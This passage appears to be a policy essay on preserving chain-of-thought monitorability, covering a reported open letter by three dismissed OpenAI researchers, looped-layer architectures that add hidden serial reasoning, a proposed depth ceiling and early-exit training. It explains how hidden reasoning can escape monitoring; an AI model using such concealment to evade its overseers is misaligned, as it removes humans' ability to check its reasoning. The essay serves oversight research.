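In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. By late 2026, three of those researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had gone further, writing in an open letter that frontier companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on it for safety.

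All three had worked on safety at OpenAI, which dismissed them around the start of October. Understanding AI reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and believe they were dismissed because they campaigned for monitorability.

The argument for restraint is that leaving out a hidden loop is easier than supervising one. Once a company's product depends on a hidden loop, each further increase in looping will look small. Understanding AI describes a fear that if a modest amount of looping proves useful, later models will loop more aggressively than Astra.

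Running a model's layers more than once may well prove useful. Understanding AI explains that a 100-layer model that runs its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer one, while using less memory and costing less to deploy. A company that gives up this technique pays more to serve each request, and a competitor that uses it can charge less or offer a better model. Industry-wide commitments, which Balesni says the three were pushing for, would reduce that disadvantage. Each company would need a way to check that the others are keeping their commitments, and disclosed depth could provide one.

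The rule should limit depth rather than ban particular techniques. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so a ban on looping would forbid one model and allow another that can hide just as much serial reasoning. A ceiling on depth would treat the two alike. It would also allow modest looping while ruling out full-bandwidth transformers that carry hidden state through a long response. However, it would not prevent the losses in readability that come from better pretraining or from a model's growing control over its chain of thought.

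Designers could also make models write out more of their reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes doing this by training models to stop forward passes early. A 28-layer model that stopped after 14 layers would have about half the usual hidden depth for that token. It would presumably need more tokens to solve the same problem, much as smaller models with longer chains take more computation to match larger ones. The goal is to keep such models competitive with those that reason in vectors, and success depends largely on whether stopping early saves at least as much computation as the extra tokens use.
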